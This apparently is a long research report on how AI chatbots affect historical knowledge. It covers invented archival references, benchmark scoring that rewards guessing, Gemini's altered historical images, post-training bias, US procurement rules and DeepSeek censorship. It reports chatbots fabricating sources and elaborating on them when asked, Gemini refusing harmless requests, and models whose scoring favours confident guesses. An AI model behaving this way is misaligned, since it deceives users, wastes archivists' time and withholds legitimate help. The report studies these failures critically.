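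Diversity rose from older to newer models in every family tested except Alibaba's Qwen, with the largest gains among the other three in OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. GPT-5 was the most varied model in the study, but its average diversity of 2,621 was still below the 3,110 average for the top 40 Google results on each topic. Models that could draw on retrieved pages gave much more varied answers than the same models working from their parameters alone. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if synthetic text comes to dominate the retrieved pages.

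The measure does not test whether claims are true, so a model that invents things freely can get a high score. This may partly explain why small models were more diverse than large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest instead that large models memorise more and therefore repeat themselves.

Variety was also unequal between countries. For eight countries, the researchers compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five countries and the local-language articles significantly more for none. All the questions were in English, which probably contributed. Claims about American topics were better represented than claims about any other country's topics. Retrieval helped American topics more than most, at least partly because the searches ran from the United States.

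The rise in diversity is good evidence that model collapse has not yet narrowed what models produce about well-known subjects, even though the newer models probably trained on more synthetic text. It is much weaker evidence about rare facts. Every country topic had a reasonably developed article on English Wikipedia, so the study left out the obscure subjects where losses would appear first.

### Text from before ChatGPT

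Researchers who want text that is almost certainly human-written use text from before late 2022. Visokay and colleagues used crawls from before 2022 to measure their rate of false alarms. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) set two detectors to flag no more than 1 per cent of articles from before March 2022. At those settings, about 4.4 per cent of 2,909 new English articles from August 2024 appeared to contain significant synthetic text. Both detectors flagged 45 of the new articles, but no old article was flagged by both, which suggests that the flags on the old articles were random mistakes.

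People sometimes compare web text from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which physicists sought out for sensitive instruments because it was free of fallout. The text is less pure than the steel, because it includes a little writing by GPT-2 and GPT-3, along with older spam and bad machine translation. But developers can still use it to keep a model close to human writing, and a historian who finds a claim on a page from 2015 can at least rule out ChatGPT as its origin.

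Selecting pages by date to avoid machine-written text works only if the dates are reliable. Anyone can put "2015" on a page written today, so the proof has to be a dated copy in the Wayback Machine or Common Crawl, where nobody can now add to the copies made before ChatGPT's release.

There is no equivalent for events since 2022. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that publishers attach cryptographic records of who wrote a text, but very few web pages have them. A page about a flood in 2024 may have been written by a witness or by a model that rewrote other pages.

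## Archival documents that chatbots invented

A language model can refer people to documents that never existed. In December 2025 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs some of the world's most used research archives, warned in its *Important notice* that ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and other chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even entire platforms. Vergano's Scientific American article *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* names two inventions that sound like things the Red Cross might have, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

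The ICRC also assures readers that failing to find a cited document does not mean the archive is hiding it. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have made up the reference. The reassurance is sensible, because someone with a precise catalogue number for a wartime file could easily suspect a cover-up when told that no such file exists.

### What the Library of Virginia estimated

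Vergano also reports an estimate by the Library of Virginia, which holds the state's archives, that ChatGPT generated 15 per cent of the reference questions it receives by email. Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* changed this to 15 per cent of all reference questions, which would include those asked by phone or in person, and replaced "ChatGPT" with generative AI in general. Both versions count AI-generated questions, only some of which contain invented references, so neither gives a hallucination rate. The estimate also comes from a single library, whose staff presumably judged by how the emails read.

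In *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023), a reference librarian at the Library of Virginia describes the library's first case of a chatbot inventing a source. Less than six months after ChatGPT's release, the librarian had to deal with an article that the chatbot had made up. By 2026 the library was getting a growing number of emails citing invented sources, often historical documents that it supposedly held.

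An invented article is fairly easy to expose, because a real one would be in a particular volume of a journal that many libraries have. Roth (2026) interviewed Marcyk, a Michigan librarian who checks where an article should be and reports that it isn't there. But an unpublished letter may exist in only one copy that no other document mentions. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

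### Why a model fills a gap

If nobody took minutes at a meeting, searching the archive's catalogue for them returns nothing. A language model without retrieval can't search the catalogue, but it has learned what archival references look like, so it can generate a well-formed one whether or not the document exists.

Chatbots can indicate that no information exists, although the ICRC states that they cannot. DeepSeek did so when Sand asked about the schoolgirl's diary. Any model can generate the words "I don't know", but training often makes a specific answer more likely.

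*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to both stages of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A model can learn to spell because spelling has patterns, but nothing about a person reveals their date of birth. A catalogue number is similar, since a letter's contents do not determine which box an archivist put it in.

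Their first result compares writing with judging. Take a mixture of statements, half of them true and half of them plausible but false, and use the model's own probabilities to sort one kind from the other. Then, approximately,

$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when sorting}$$

If a model would misjudge 10 per cent of statements of a given kind as true or false, at least about 20 per cent of the statements of that kind that it writes will contain errors. This holds even if the training data contains no false statements, provided that there are far more ways to be wrong than right and the model's probabilities fit its training data well.

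Researchers can also estimate a minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net. Statisticians would estimate about a 20 per cent chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet caught, because a sample with many species seen only once has probably missed many others. By the same reasoning, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. It has learned to state birthdays as readily as its training texts do, even for people whose birthdays were not in the data.

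Archives hold many facts like this. A finding aid, which lists a collection's contents, may be the only web page that mentions a particular folder, and many folders appear on no web page.

### Training that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, and to some extent it does, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the standard tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, therefore scores better than admitting ignorance. A developer who picks the version of a model with the best test scores will tend to pick one that guesses.

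Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs a point. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

This is positive only when *p* is above one half, and guessing a birthday at random now loses about 0.99 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues want developers to score the main tests more like this. They doubt that adding more hallucination tests would help, because a model could do badly on those and still top the rankings that people look at.

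According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during post-training also often prefer confident, fluent ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Sand thinks chatbots fabricate because companies designed them to keep users hooked. That may contribute, but the scoring would produce guesses even if no company wanted to hold users' attention.

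It is less clear how far hallucination can be reduced. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. But the proof counts any departure from the correct answer as a hallucination, while a librarian would be happy with "I don't know". The same review cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well whether their answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues, more pessimistically, that models systematically overestimate their chance of being correct. Models probably have some of the information they need to decide when not to answer, but success on multiple-choice questions doesn't guarantee that they will have it for a question about one folder in Geneva.

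### *Der Giftpilz* in three sessions

Waddington asked ChatGPT exactly when *Der Giftpilz* came out because its timing relative to the events of 1938 affects how historians read it. Germany annexed Austria in March, an international conference at Evian discussed Jewish refugees in July, and the November pogrom followed. ChatGPT first named Julius Streicher, the book's publisher, as its author instead of Ernst Hiemer, and Waddington corrected the mistake. Later in the same session, ChatGPT produced the genuine lead to Goebbels's diary, but it contradicted that lead when she returned to the question another time.

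In a third session, ChatGPT linked to what it described as a scholarly resource. The link led to a file in the Internet Archive, which Waddington recognised as a neo-Nazi edition of the book only when she opened it. Its preface honoured the publisher as a martyr.

A reader could correct the wrong author with any good library catalogue. The false claim that Goebbels never mentioned the book is harder to catch than an invented diary entry would have been, because it gives a reader no reason to open the diary. Looking up an invented entry would have shown that it didn't exist. The link would have passed the usual test for invented references, since the file exists and contains the right book. To spot the problem, a reader has to ask who produced the edition and why. Waddington caught all of these errors because she already knew the subject. She points out that a student might have left with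 the wrong author and a link to neo-Nazi propaganda, unaware of the diary entry.

Giving a model the document doesn't always prevent errors. Waddington gave Gemini a passage from *Mein Kampf* and asked for a source analysis. Gemini attributed it to *The Future of War* by the British military writer Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and gave a plausible interpretation based on that attribution. Another system described an antisemitic German election poster in detail but mistook a group of caricatured Jewish politicians for idealised "Aryans", a distinction on which the poster's whole argument depends. A blind researcher relying on the description would have had no way to notice the error.

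Waddington collected these failures from seven chatbots over two and a half years. He does not give an error rate, so the examples show what kinds of errors occur but not how often.

### A diary that nobody wrote

Jordan Sand asked three chatbots his question after finding a strange misquotation in a student's paper. He wondered whether a model had acquired his unpublished translation of the schoolgirl's diary. The false answers convinced him that none had, but they contained clues to where the invented material came from.

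According to Gemini Pro, the diary opened with the words "Now begins our cave life". Sand traced the phrase to the diary of an unidentified Japanese soldier, which popular online accounts of the battle often quote. Gemini Pro also described the girl moving from pride and duty to deep disillusionment as American ships filled the horizon. In her real entry, she hopes to become as strong as the women who died on Saipan.

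Gemini Pro's invented version of the diary supports the opposite conclusion. A student who relied on it would believe that an eyewitness had seen through the war, which is closer to what a modern reader expects. ChatGPT called this privately printed diary one of the most frequently cited. When asked for their sources, both chatbots elaborated on what they had already made up.

His question did not mention the battle or say that the girl had been on the island. Sand thinks the models added both because nearly all English writing that connects Japan with Saipan is about the fighting. He calls this the lowest common denominator problem. A model with no details about one obscure diary fills the gap with details from the famous ones, and the result is harder to recognise as false because parts of it are real.

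### How well models do on history questions

Newer models do very well on school history. In *Lost in Historical Time?*, Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the Polish school-leaving exams in history from 2023 to 2025, asking each question three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 96.6 per cent of the marks and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.2 per cent, while the average human candidate got 44.1 per cent. Even the weakest model did better than about 94 per cent of the candidates.

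The papers and official answers are online, so some models may have seen them in training. Trzoss and colleagues reply that the models lost the most marks on questions about recent Polish history that depend on local knowledge, which would be unexpected if they had memorised the answers. Six of the eight models did noticeably worse on Polish history than on world history, by up to 10.8 percentage points, while the two best models showed hardly any gap.

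About 8 per cent of the short answers got no marks, and these are more informative than the averages. One question gave two fragments of a chronicle and asked which described the later events. Six models got it wrong on every attempt because they compared what the fragments said without considering who had written them or in what circumstances. In other answers, the models named the right people and ideas but put them in the wrong period or order. Newer models did not always do better on individual questions. GPT-5.4 answered the chronicle question correctly but usually failed to identify the oldest of three documents, which the older Gemini 2.5 Pro identified every time.

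Some essay topics contained a claim that a good candidate should dispute, such as that the wars with Turkey were the main cause of Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 agreed with such claims in two-thirds of its essays. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 marks out of 15, almost the same as the 14.69 for those that argued the right side. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the essay marking rewards fluent writing more than historical thinking, which is a criticism of the exam as much as of the models.

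An exam also makes a chatbot look better than archival work would, because the examiners supply real sources and choose subjects that schools teach. They give no credit for "I don't know", so a chatbot can score highly and still habitually invent answers about things that no school teaches.

In *Can LLMs Act as Historians?*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which were held for more than 1,300 years. Even the best models struggled with questions that, like historical research, required them to reason from evidence.

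In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models for hallucination directly, using 827 questions in Arabic, and had human annotators label the answers. Alansari and Luqman marked which questions depend on history and included some that have no answer, where the right response is to say so. They chose most of the questions by trying candidates on several models and keeping those most likely to trigger hallucinations. The set is therefore useful for comparing models and finding their weak points, but a model's error rate on it would greatly overstate how often the model is wrong about history in ordinary use.

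The best-known older test is HiST-LLM, which Hauser and colleagues published in 2024. It draws on Seshat, a databank in which scholars record facts about past societies, such as whether a state had a professional army. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) gives its size as 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies, from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 per cent on questions with four options, where guessing would score about 25. That result applies only to the models of 2024. Nobody seems to have published a rerun, and in June 2026 *Reasoning4Sciences* found no systematic comparison on historical tasks between ordinary models and those that work through a problem before answering. A rerun would be valuable because Seshat covers many societies that schools rarely teach about.

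### How invented sources spread

An invented reference does more damage once someone publishes it than in a private chat, where it misleads one person. A medical experiment shows how quickly that can happen. NDTV's *Researchers Invented A Fake Eye Condition* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunstrom of the University of Gothenburg made up a disease called bixonimania and posted two papers about it under an imaginary author's name. The papers included the statement "this entire paper is made up", but within weeks Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT were describing the disease as real. Researchers in India then cited the papers in the journal *Cureus*.

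A person wrote these fakes on purpose, and the chatbots began to change their answers after she publicised the experiment. When a chatbot invents a document by accident, nobody knows it is false, so nobody can disclose the error.

Tokyo Weekender reports that the Japanese broadcaster NHK investigated AI-generated videos of kamikaze pilots, which had drawn more than 100 million views in two years. Many add colour to a real wartime photograph and make the young men turn their heads and laugh. NHK suspected that some of the wills presented as the pilots' own were fabricated. It also found videos that confused the kamikaze with the Kaiten, Japan's manned torpedoes.

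Historians can check a suspicious will if it names the pilot who wrote it. The Chiran Peace Museum keeps thousands of kamikaze pilots' letters, photographs and belongings, including those of Toshio Anazawa, who wrote to his fiancée shortly before his death. But historians have no name to look up when a will is attributed only to "a young pilot". Someone who was ten when the war ended is now 91, so soon no one will be left who can dispute such a will from memory.

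The footage can affect people even if they do not believe it. Tokyo Weekender cites a 2025 experiment with 200 participants in which AI-altered images and videos increased false memories, and videos made from altered photographs had the strongest effect. The experiment was small and did not test beliefs about the war, but it gives reason to doubt that a "made with AI" label would solve the problem.

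Fake still images can rank above genuine ones in search results. In Pursuit's *AI is distorting archaeology and flattening Indigenous Knowledge* (2026), three University of Melbourne researchers report that a Google image search for "cultural heritage Australia" returned, near the top, a picture of giant carved stone heads in a red desert that do not exist. They compare such images with older myths about the sunken Pacific continents of Mu and Lemuria, which also involve a mysterious lost civilisation and attract more attention than careful archaeology does.

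A picture like this usually lacks the published record that a real discovery would leave. AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* examined a supposed photograph of rock art from the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. The archaeologist Sven Ouzman pointed out that academics would have rushed to publish a genuine find, yet only non-academic sources mentioned it. A reverse image search found only social media posts. This reasoning works well only for spectacular finds, because academics don't rush to publish ordinary documents such as routine letters.

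### What a catalogue can settle

Librarians' reports are mixed on whether the problem is easing. The Library of Virginia accepts that outright falsehoods may be less common than in the early days of chatbots, while Marcyk told Roth that invented references have become harder to spot because they sound more plausible. An archive can also receive more invented references while models improve. If the share of answers with an invented reference halves but three times as many people ask, the archive receives 50% more of them.

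McQuirter (2026), reference archivist at the Hagley Museum and Library in Delaware, reports in *AI for Archival Research?* that chatbots now point people to Hagley who might never have noticed its collections. But they also list items that Hagley does not have, and new material that its archivists have not yet processed. McQuirter asks researchers to check every find in Hagley's online databases before they request it. The ICRC gives similar advice and recommends consulting published scholarship that cites its files, because a historian who has used a document will have recorded where it is.

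A catalogue search takes a few minutes and will expose most invented catalogue numbers, journals and repositories. It is less conclusive for single documents, because archivists often describe a box or a series without listing every letter in it, and unprocessed collections may not appear at all. The catalogue may confirm that a minister's correspondence exists but not show whether it includes a particular letter, so someone has to check the box itself. Someone also has to read the document when the reference is real, because a chatbot may have misdescribed what it says.

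Some institutions have connected a model to their own holdings. According to *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, the public can already use such assistants to explore the archives of the European Parliament and the Luxembourg National Library. If an assistant copies each reference number from a catalogue record, it should rarely give a false one, but it could still misread the document, as Gemini misread *Mein Kampf*.

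Falls told Vergano that the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their references and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably limit the time its staff spend on verification. This is a reasonable way to protect a small staff, but a librarian with a time limit may give up on genuine references as well as invented ones. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be fairly sure that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, and would keep looking. Now a genuine reference to an obscure letter looks much like an invented one.

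## Gemini's pictures of historical people and the values added in post-training

In February 2024, Google's Gemini changed the race or sex of some historical figures when it drew them, because Google had adjusted the software to show a range of people. A chatbot that invents a letter is usually filling a gap in what it has learned, but Gemini's training pictures almost certainly included many portraits of the American Founding Fathers, who were all white men.

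### The pictures and Google's explanation

Google launched Gemini's image generator at the start of February 2024, using a model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Black Vikings and Black Nazi soldiers, and Gizmodo (2024) reported that Gemini also seemed to refuse requests for pictures of white people. On 22 February, Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people.

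A day later, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice-president Raghavan (2024) blamed two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show various kinds of people, because someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog may well want that variety. The tuning did not make an exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

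Google tuned Gemini to vary the people it drew because an image generator tends to repeat the proportions in its training pictures, and might otherwise draw nearly every doctor as a white man. An imaginary doctor can be of any race without contradicting a historical record. Variety can even make pictures of the past more accurate. Historians often estimate that about a quarter of the cowboys in the American West were Black, but few old Westerns reflect this.

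People complained about the errors they recognised and cared about. A picture of a white Viking in a horned helmet would have caused no scandal, although Vikings did not wear horned helmets. Even a picture with every detail right would not be historical evidence, because no real person sat for it.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the responses completely unacceptable in a note to staff that NPR (2024) obtained. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing. Google restored the ability to generate pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers.

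Raghavan did not explain how the tuning worked. It may have changed the model's parameters, or the software may have added words to people's requests before the model received them. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 added words to requests in this way in 2022. Users found out when they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying the text, and some of the signs had words such as "black" or "female" on them.

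### How a developer's values reach an account of the past

Chatbots that write text go through similar adjustments, but the effects are harder to see. About 65,000 workers stopped work in the Seattle General Strike, from 6 to 11 February 1919. The unions called it solidarity with the city's shipyard workers, and the mayor, Ole Hanson, called it an attempted revolution. After pretraining alone, a model has probably learned from texts that take each view and can write in either voice, depending on the prompt. Post-training makes some versions more likely than others.

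Post-training usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to predict just as it earlier learned to predict web pages. Suppose the examples on controversial subjects all list arguments for each side. The model will learn to do the same when asked about the strike, even if no example mentions Seattle.

In preference training, which usually comes next, a person or another model picks the better of two answers. One answer about the strike might open with shipyard wages and the other with the fear of revolution. If the raters consistently prefer the first kind of opening, training makes it more common. One widely used method looks for the model that maximises

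$$\text{average score} - \beta \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The score comes from a second model that has learned to predict the raters' choices. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how far the language model's probabilities have moved since it finished training on example answers, and β sets how heavily that change is penalized. A large β therefore preserves whatever values the language model learned from the example answers.

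Many developers also write down principles for how their models should behave. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents of this kind, which cover political controversies among other topics. A developer can give such a document to a model that writes or grades training answers, so one sentence about fairness to both sides may influence many thousands of answers.

A company can also add hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, to every request. Changing these instructions doesn't alter the model's parameters, so the company can do it in minutes and users may never know. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the chatbot Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts in 2025 after its developer, xAI, changed its instructions to permit "politically incorrect" claims.

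*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* warns that safeguards against hateful text can stop a model from answering questions about historical violence. Someone who asks what a lynch mob did may then get a refusal or a vague paragraph, even though the safeguards were meant to protect the people such mobs attacked.

### Which stage matters most

Researchers have begun to measure these stages separately, but most of their evidence is about present-day politics and psychology, not history.

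Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (*Value Drifts*, 2025) followed four small open models from Meta and Alibaba through post-training. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion, and another model judged whether each answer was supportive, opposed or neutral. They trained the models on two popular sets of example answers, WildChat and Alpaca. WildChat consists of real conversations with an early ChatGPT, and 72 per cent of its relevant answers were neutral. Alpaca was generated by a model, and 67 per cent of its relevant answers were supportive.

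The models quickly took on the slant of their training examples. After training on WildChat, one Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and the shift happened in the first tenth of training. When trained on Alpaca instead, the same model became 15 points more likely to give a supportive answer and hardly more likely to give a neutral one. People made these datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer can pass on a slant without intending to.

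Preference training on two standard collections generally changed much less, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differed in style and took the same position. The size of the change varied, however. On climate change, one method raised support by 27 points, a larger shift than Alpaca had produced in the Llama model on immigration. When Bhatia and colleagues made their own pairs, in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, a method without a separate scoring model raised support on immigration by 53 points, while the method with the β penalty did not change it. Preference training can evidently change a model's values a great deal if the developer chooses pairs of answers that take opposing positions.

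Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, tested how well language models imitate people. They gave the models transcripts of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured the probability each model assigned to what the participant did next. In almost every comparison, a model predicted people's behavior better before post-training than after it. The average differences were small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations, but in Alibaba's Qwen family the gap for models trained to follow instructions grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Giving the models a participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference.

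This is a reason to be careful with a chatbot that plays a Seattle shopkeeper of 1919, since post-training may have removed some of the errors and habits of thought that real people have. The evidence is indirect because all the participants were modern. Training models only on old text addresses a separate problem, which is knowledge of later events. Post-training need not make a model less like real people. After researchers trained one model further on such experiments, it predicted people better, even in new tasks.

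Post-training may hide a model's views without removing them. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on 84 unfinished sentences, a few of them about historical events, such as "The Vietnam War was...". Before post-training, the model often took sides. It completed "Donald Trump's presidency was" with "a disaster for the environment", and wrote about a conservative think tank in the think tank's own voice. After post-training, it gave dates, lists and arguments for each side.

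Tam also used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates Republican text from Democratic text. After post-training, the 84 sentences covered less than a quarter of their earlier range along this direction. The direction was still there, and artificially pushing the model along it could reverse the model's position on an issue. Tam concludes that post-training disconnects partisan knowledge from the output without deleting it, and fears that a chatbot might reconnect the two once it has inferred a user's politics. Tam did not test whether chatbots do this, and examined only one small model from 2024. If they do, two students with different politics could unknowingly get different accounts of the same strike from one chatbot.

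### Whether readers' opinions change

Shu and colleagues directly tested accounts of the past, using the Seattle strike and the Third World Liberation Front, a group of student organisations that campaigned in 1968 for university courses on the history of people of colour. Each of 1,912 American participants read summaries of both. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had asked for a plain, liberal or conservative account. All the summaries were factually accurate. The participants then gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

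| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, plain | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

A difference of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten moved one step along the scale and the others stayed put. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell, the senior researcher, calls the effects modest but thinks they could add up for people who often ask chatbots for facts. That is possible, but the experiment measured opinions right after a single reading, so nobody knows whether the effects last.

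The result for the plain summaries is also the least certain. When the researchers divided the readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the plain summaries had no significant effect on any group, and a further analysis found moderate evidence that they had no effect. The liberal summaries shifted all three groups by about 0.2, while the conservative summaries had a clear effect only on conservatives.

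The comparison also does not show which text was fairer. Wikipedia's volunteers choose what to put first too, so the plain summaries may have been closer to the centre than Wikipedia or further from it. The researchers also found a liberal framing in GPT-4o's summaries of many similar events, but they could not tell whether it came from pretraining or post-training.

### Two accurate accounts of one strike

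Here is a short history of the Seattle strike:

> Shipyard workers whose pay the government had controlled during the war went on strike for a rise. Other unions stopped work in sympathy but kept the hospital laundries running and served thousands of meals a day. The mayor threatened martial law, and after five days the strikers went back to work having won nothing.

And here is another:

> Fifteen months after the Bolsheviks took power in Russia, a committee of unions shut down an American city and decided which services could run. Their newspaper had announced that no one knew where the strike would lead. The mayor called in soldiers and extra police, and within five days the strike had collapsed with no deaths.

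Every sentence in both versions is accurate, but most readers would finish the first with more sympathy for the strikers. Printing the two together would be fairer, though one would still have to come first. Balancing two sides also requires deciding who the sides are, and the combined version would treat the strike as a contest between the mayor and the white unions, even though Japanese unions joined it too. The strike committee let the Japanese unions' delegates attend but not vote.

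An account with no point of view is therefore impossible at this length, and probably at any length. Tam argues the same about chatbots, since choosing which fact to lead with and how much space to give it involves values, whether or not anyone intends it to. Accuracy is a more realistic aim. Nobody died in the strike, so a summary that described street battles would be as wrong as a picture of a Black George Washington. Giving both sides equal space would also mislead when a government denies an event that happened.

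A writer can also attribute a judgement to the person who made it. "An attempted revolution" is slanted when a chatbot says it in its own voice, but readers can check the statement "Hanson called it an attempted revolution" because Hanson's statement and the unions' newspaper both survive. Historians have always written slanted accounts, and readers have corrected for them by comparing books. That gets harder when one company's choice of emphasis shapes the answers that hundreds of millions of people receive.

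### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites the altered depictions of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings and attributes them to training that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of accuracy. The order tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and neutral. To be truthful, models must, among other things, give priority to "historical accuracy" and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. To keep models neutral, developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

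The order's supporters argue that because so many Americans will learn from AI, the government should not pay for models that distort facts to suit an ideology, though it should hesitate to regulate what private customers buy. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in their models. A later Washington Post analysis of about 29 sensitive issues, summarised in the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), gave the supporters some support. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on nearly all of the issues. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43 per cent of the time, gave both sides 47 per cent of the time and never gave only the right-leaning view. Such results depend partly on the test. Tam argues that questions which force a choice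 can produce a left-leaning score from a model that would otherwise present both sides.

The budget office followed with guidance in December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to get a vendor's rules on acceptable use, a technical summary of the model, instructions for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask about post-training, system prompts and tests for bias. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it. The order's best-known examples are pictures, but its binding rules cover models that write text, and agencies need to apply them to image generators only "where practicable". Neither the order nor the guidance defines historical accuracy.

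The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since dropped the phrase "historical accuracy" from its AI contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), had copied both the phrase and the ban on partisan judgements. Software companies objected that the standards were vague and that no language model is perfectly accurate. The final clause, quoted in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, requires only "reasonable efforts" towards "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause has applied to new solicitations since 19 October, while formal rulemaking continues separately.

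The Pentagon has stayed closer to the order. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October calls compliance mandatory and supplies model contract language. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* adds that a contractor gets 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about an AI system's answer.

Critics disagree about whether the rules are too weak or too strong. Hickok (2026) objects that vendors can evaluate themselves. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, who welcomed GSA's cuts as a sign that the original principles were unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, worries that officials could call any content they dislike "ideological"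 and refuse to work with the company behind it. Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, rejects the assumption that a well-designed model produces neutral truth.

McSherry's worry seems the most serious one for history. The order lists "systemic racism" among the ideas that distort models, but a historian can hardly describe the segregation laws of the American South without a similar idea. A cautious vendor might train its model to avoid the subject, which would make the answers less accurate even though the rule requires accuracy. There seems to be no documented case of this so far.

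AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) compares the order to China's state-driven approach to AI. The resemblance is limited because the order applies only to what agencies buy and lets vendors meet the neutrality rule by disclosing their system prompts or evaluations. A company could comply by adding hidden instructions only to requests from its government customers. If it retrained its main model instead, the change would also affect the answers given to students and everyone else who asks that model about the past.

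## DeepSeek and events that governments deny

The American order on "woke AI" covers only what federal agencies buy, but China regulates the chatbots that companies offer to the public. According to Digi24's *Până unde merge cenzura în China*, rules introduced in 2023 require AI companies to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that harms the nation's image. Many Chinese models are free to download, so people outside China use them too. One is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Users soon noticed that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

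### Refusals and recited answers

On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops shot their way through crowds in Beijing to clear pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square. They killed at least several hundred people, mostly on the roads leading to the square. When Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked DeepSeek's R1 to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it apologised and declined to answer.

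R1 did answer a question about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, but with almost no history. It called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and looked forward to reunification under the Communist Party. It did not mention that no Chinese emperor ruled the island before the 1680s, or that Japan ruled it from 1895 to 1945. It also left out the killing of thousands of Taiwanese by Nationalist troops from the mainland in 1947, which turned many others towards independence.

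R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in both cases it skipped this step. Naseh and colleagues treated missing reasoning as a sign of censorship. They collected questions on subjects that are sensitive in China, removed any that other companies' models classified as unsafe, and kept those that R1, without reasoning, either refused to answer or answered by reciting an official position. Of the 10,030 questions they kept, R1 recited a position on 97.3 per cent and refused 2.7 per cent.

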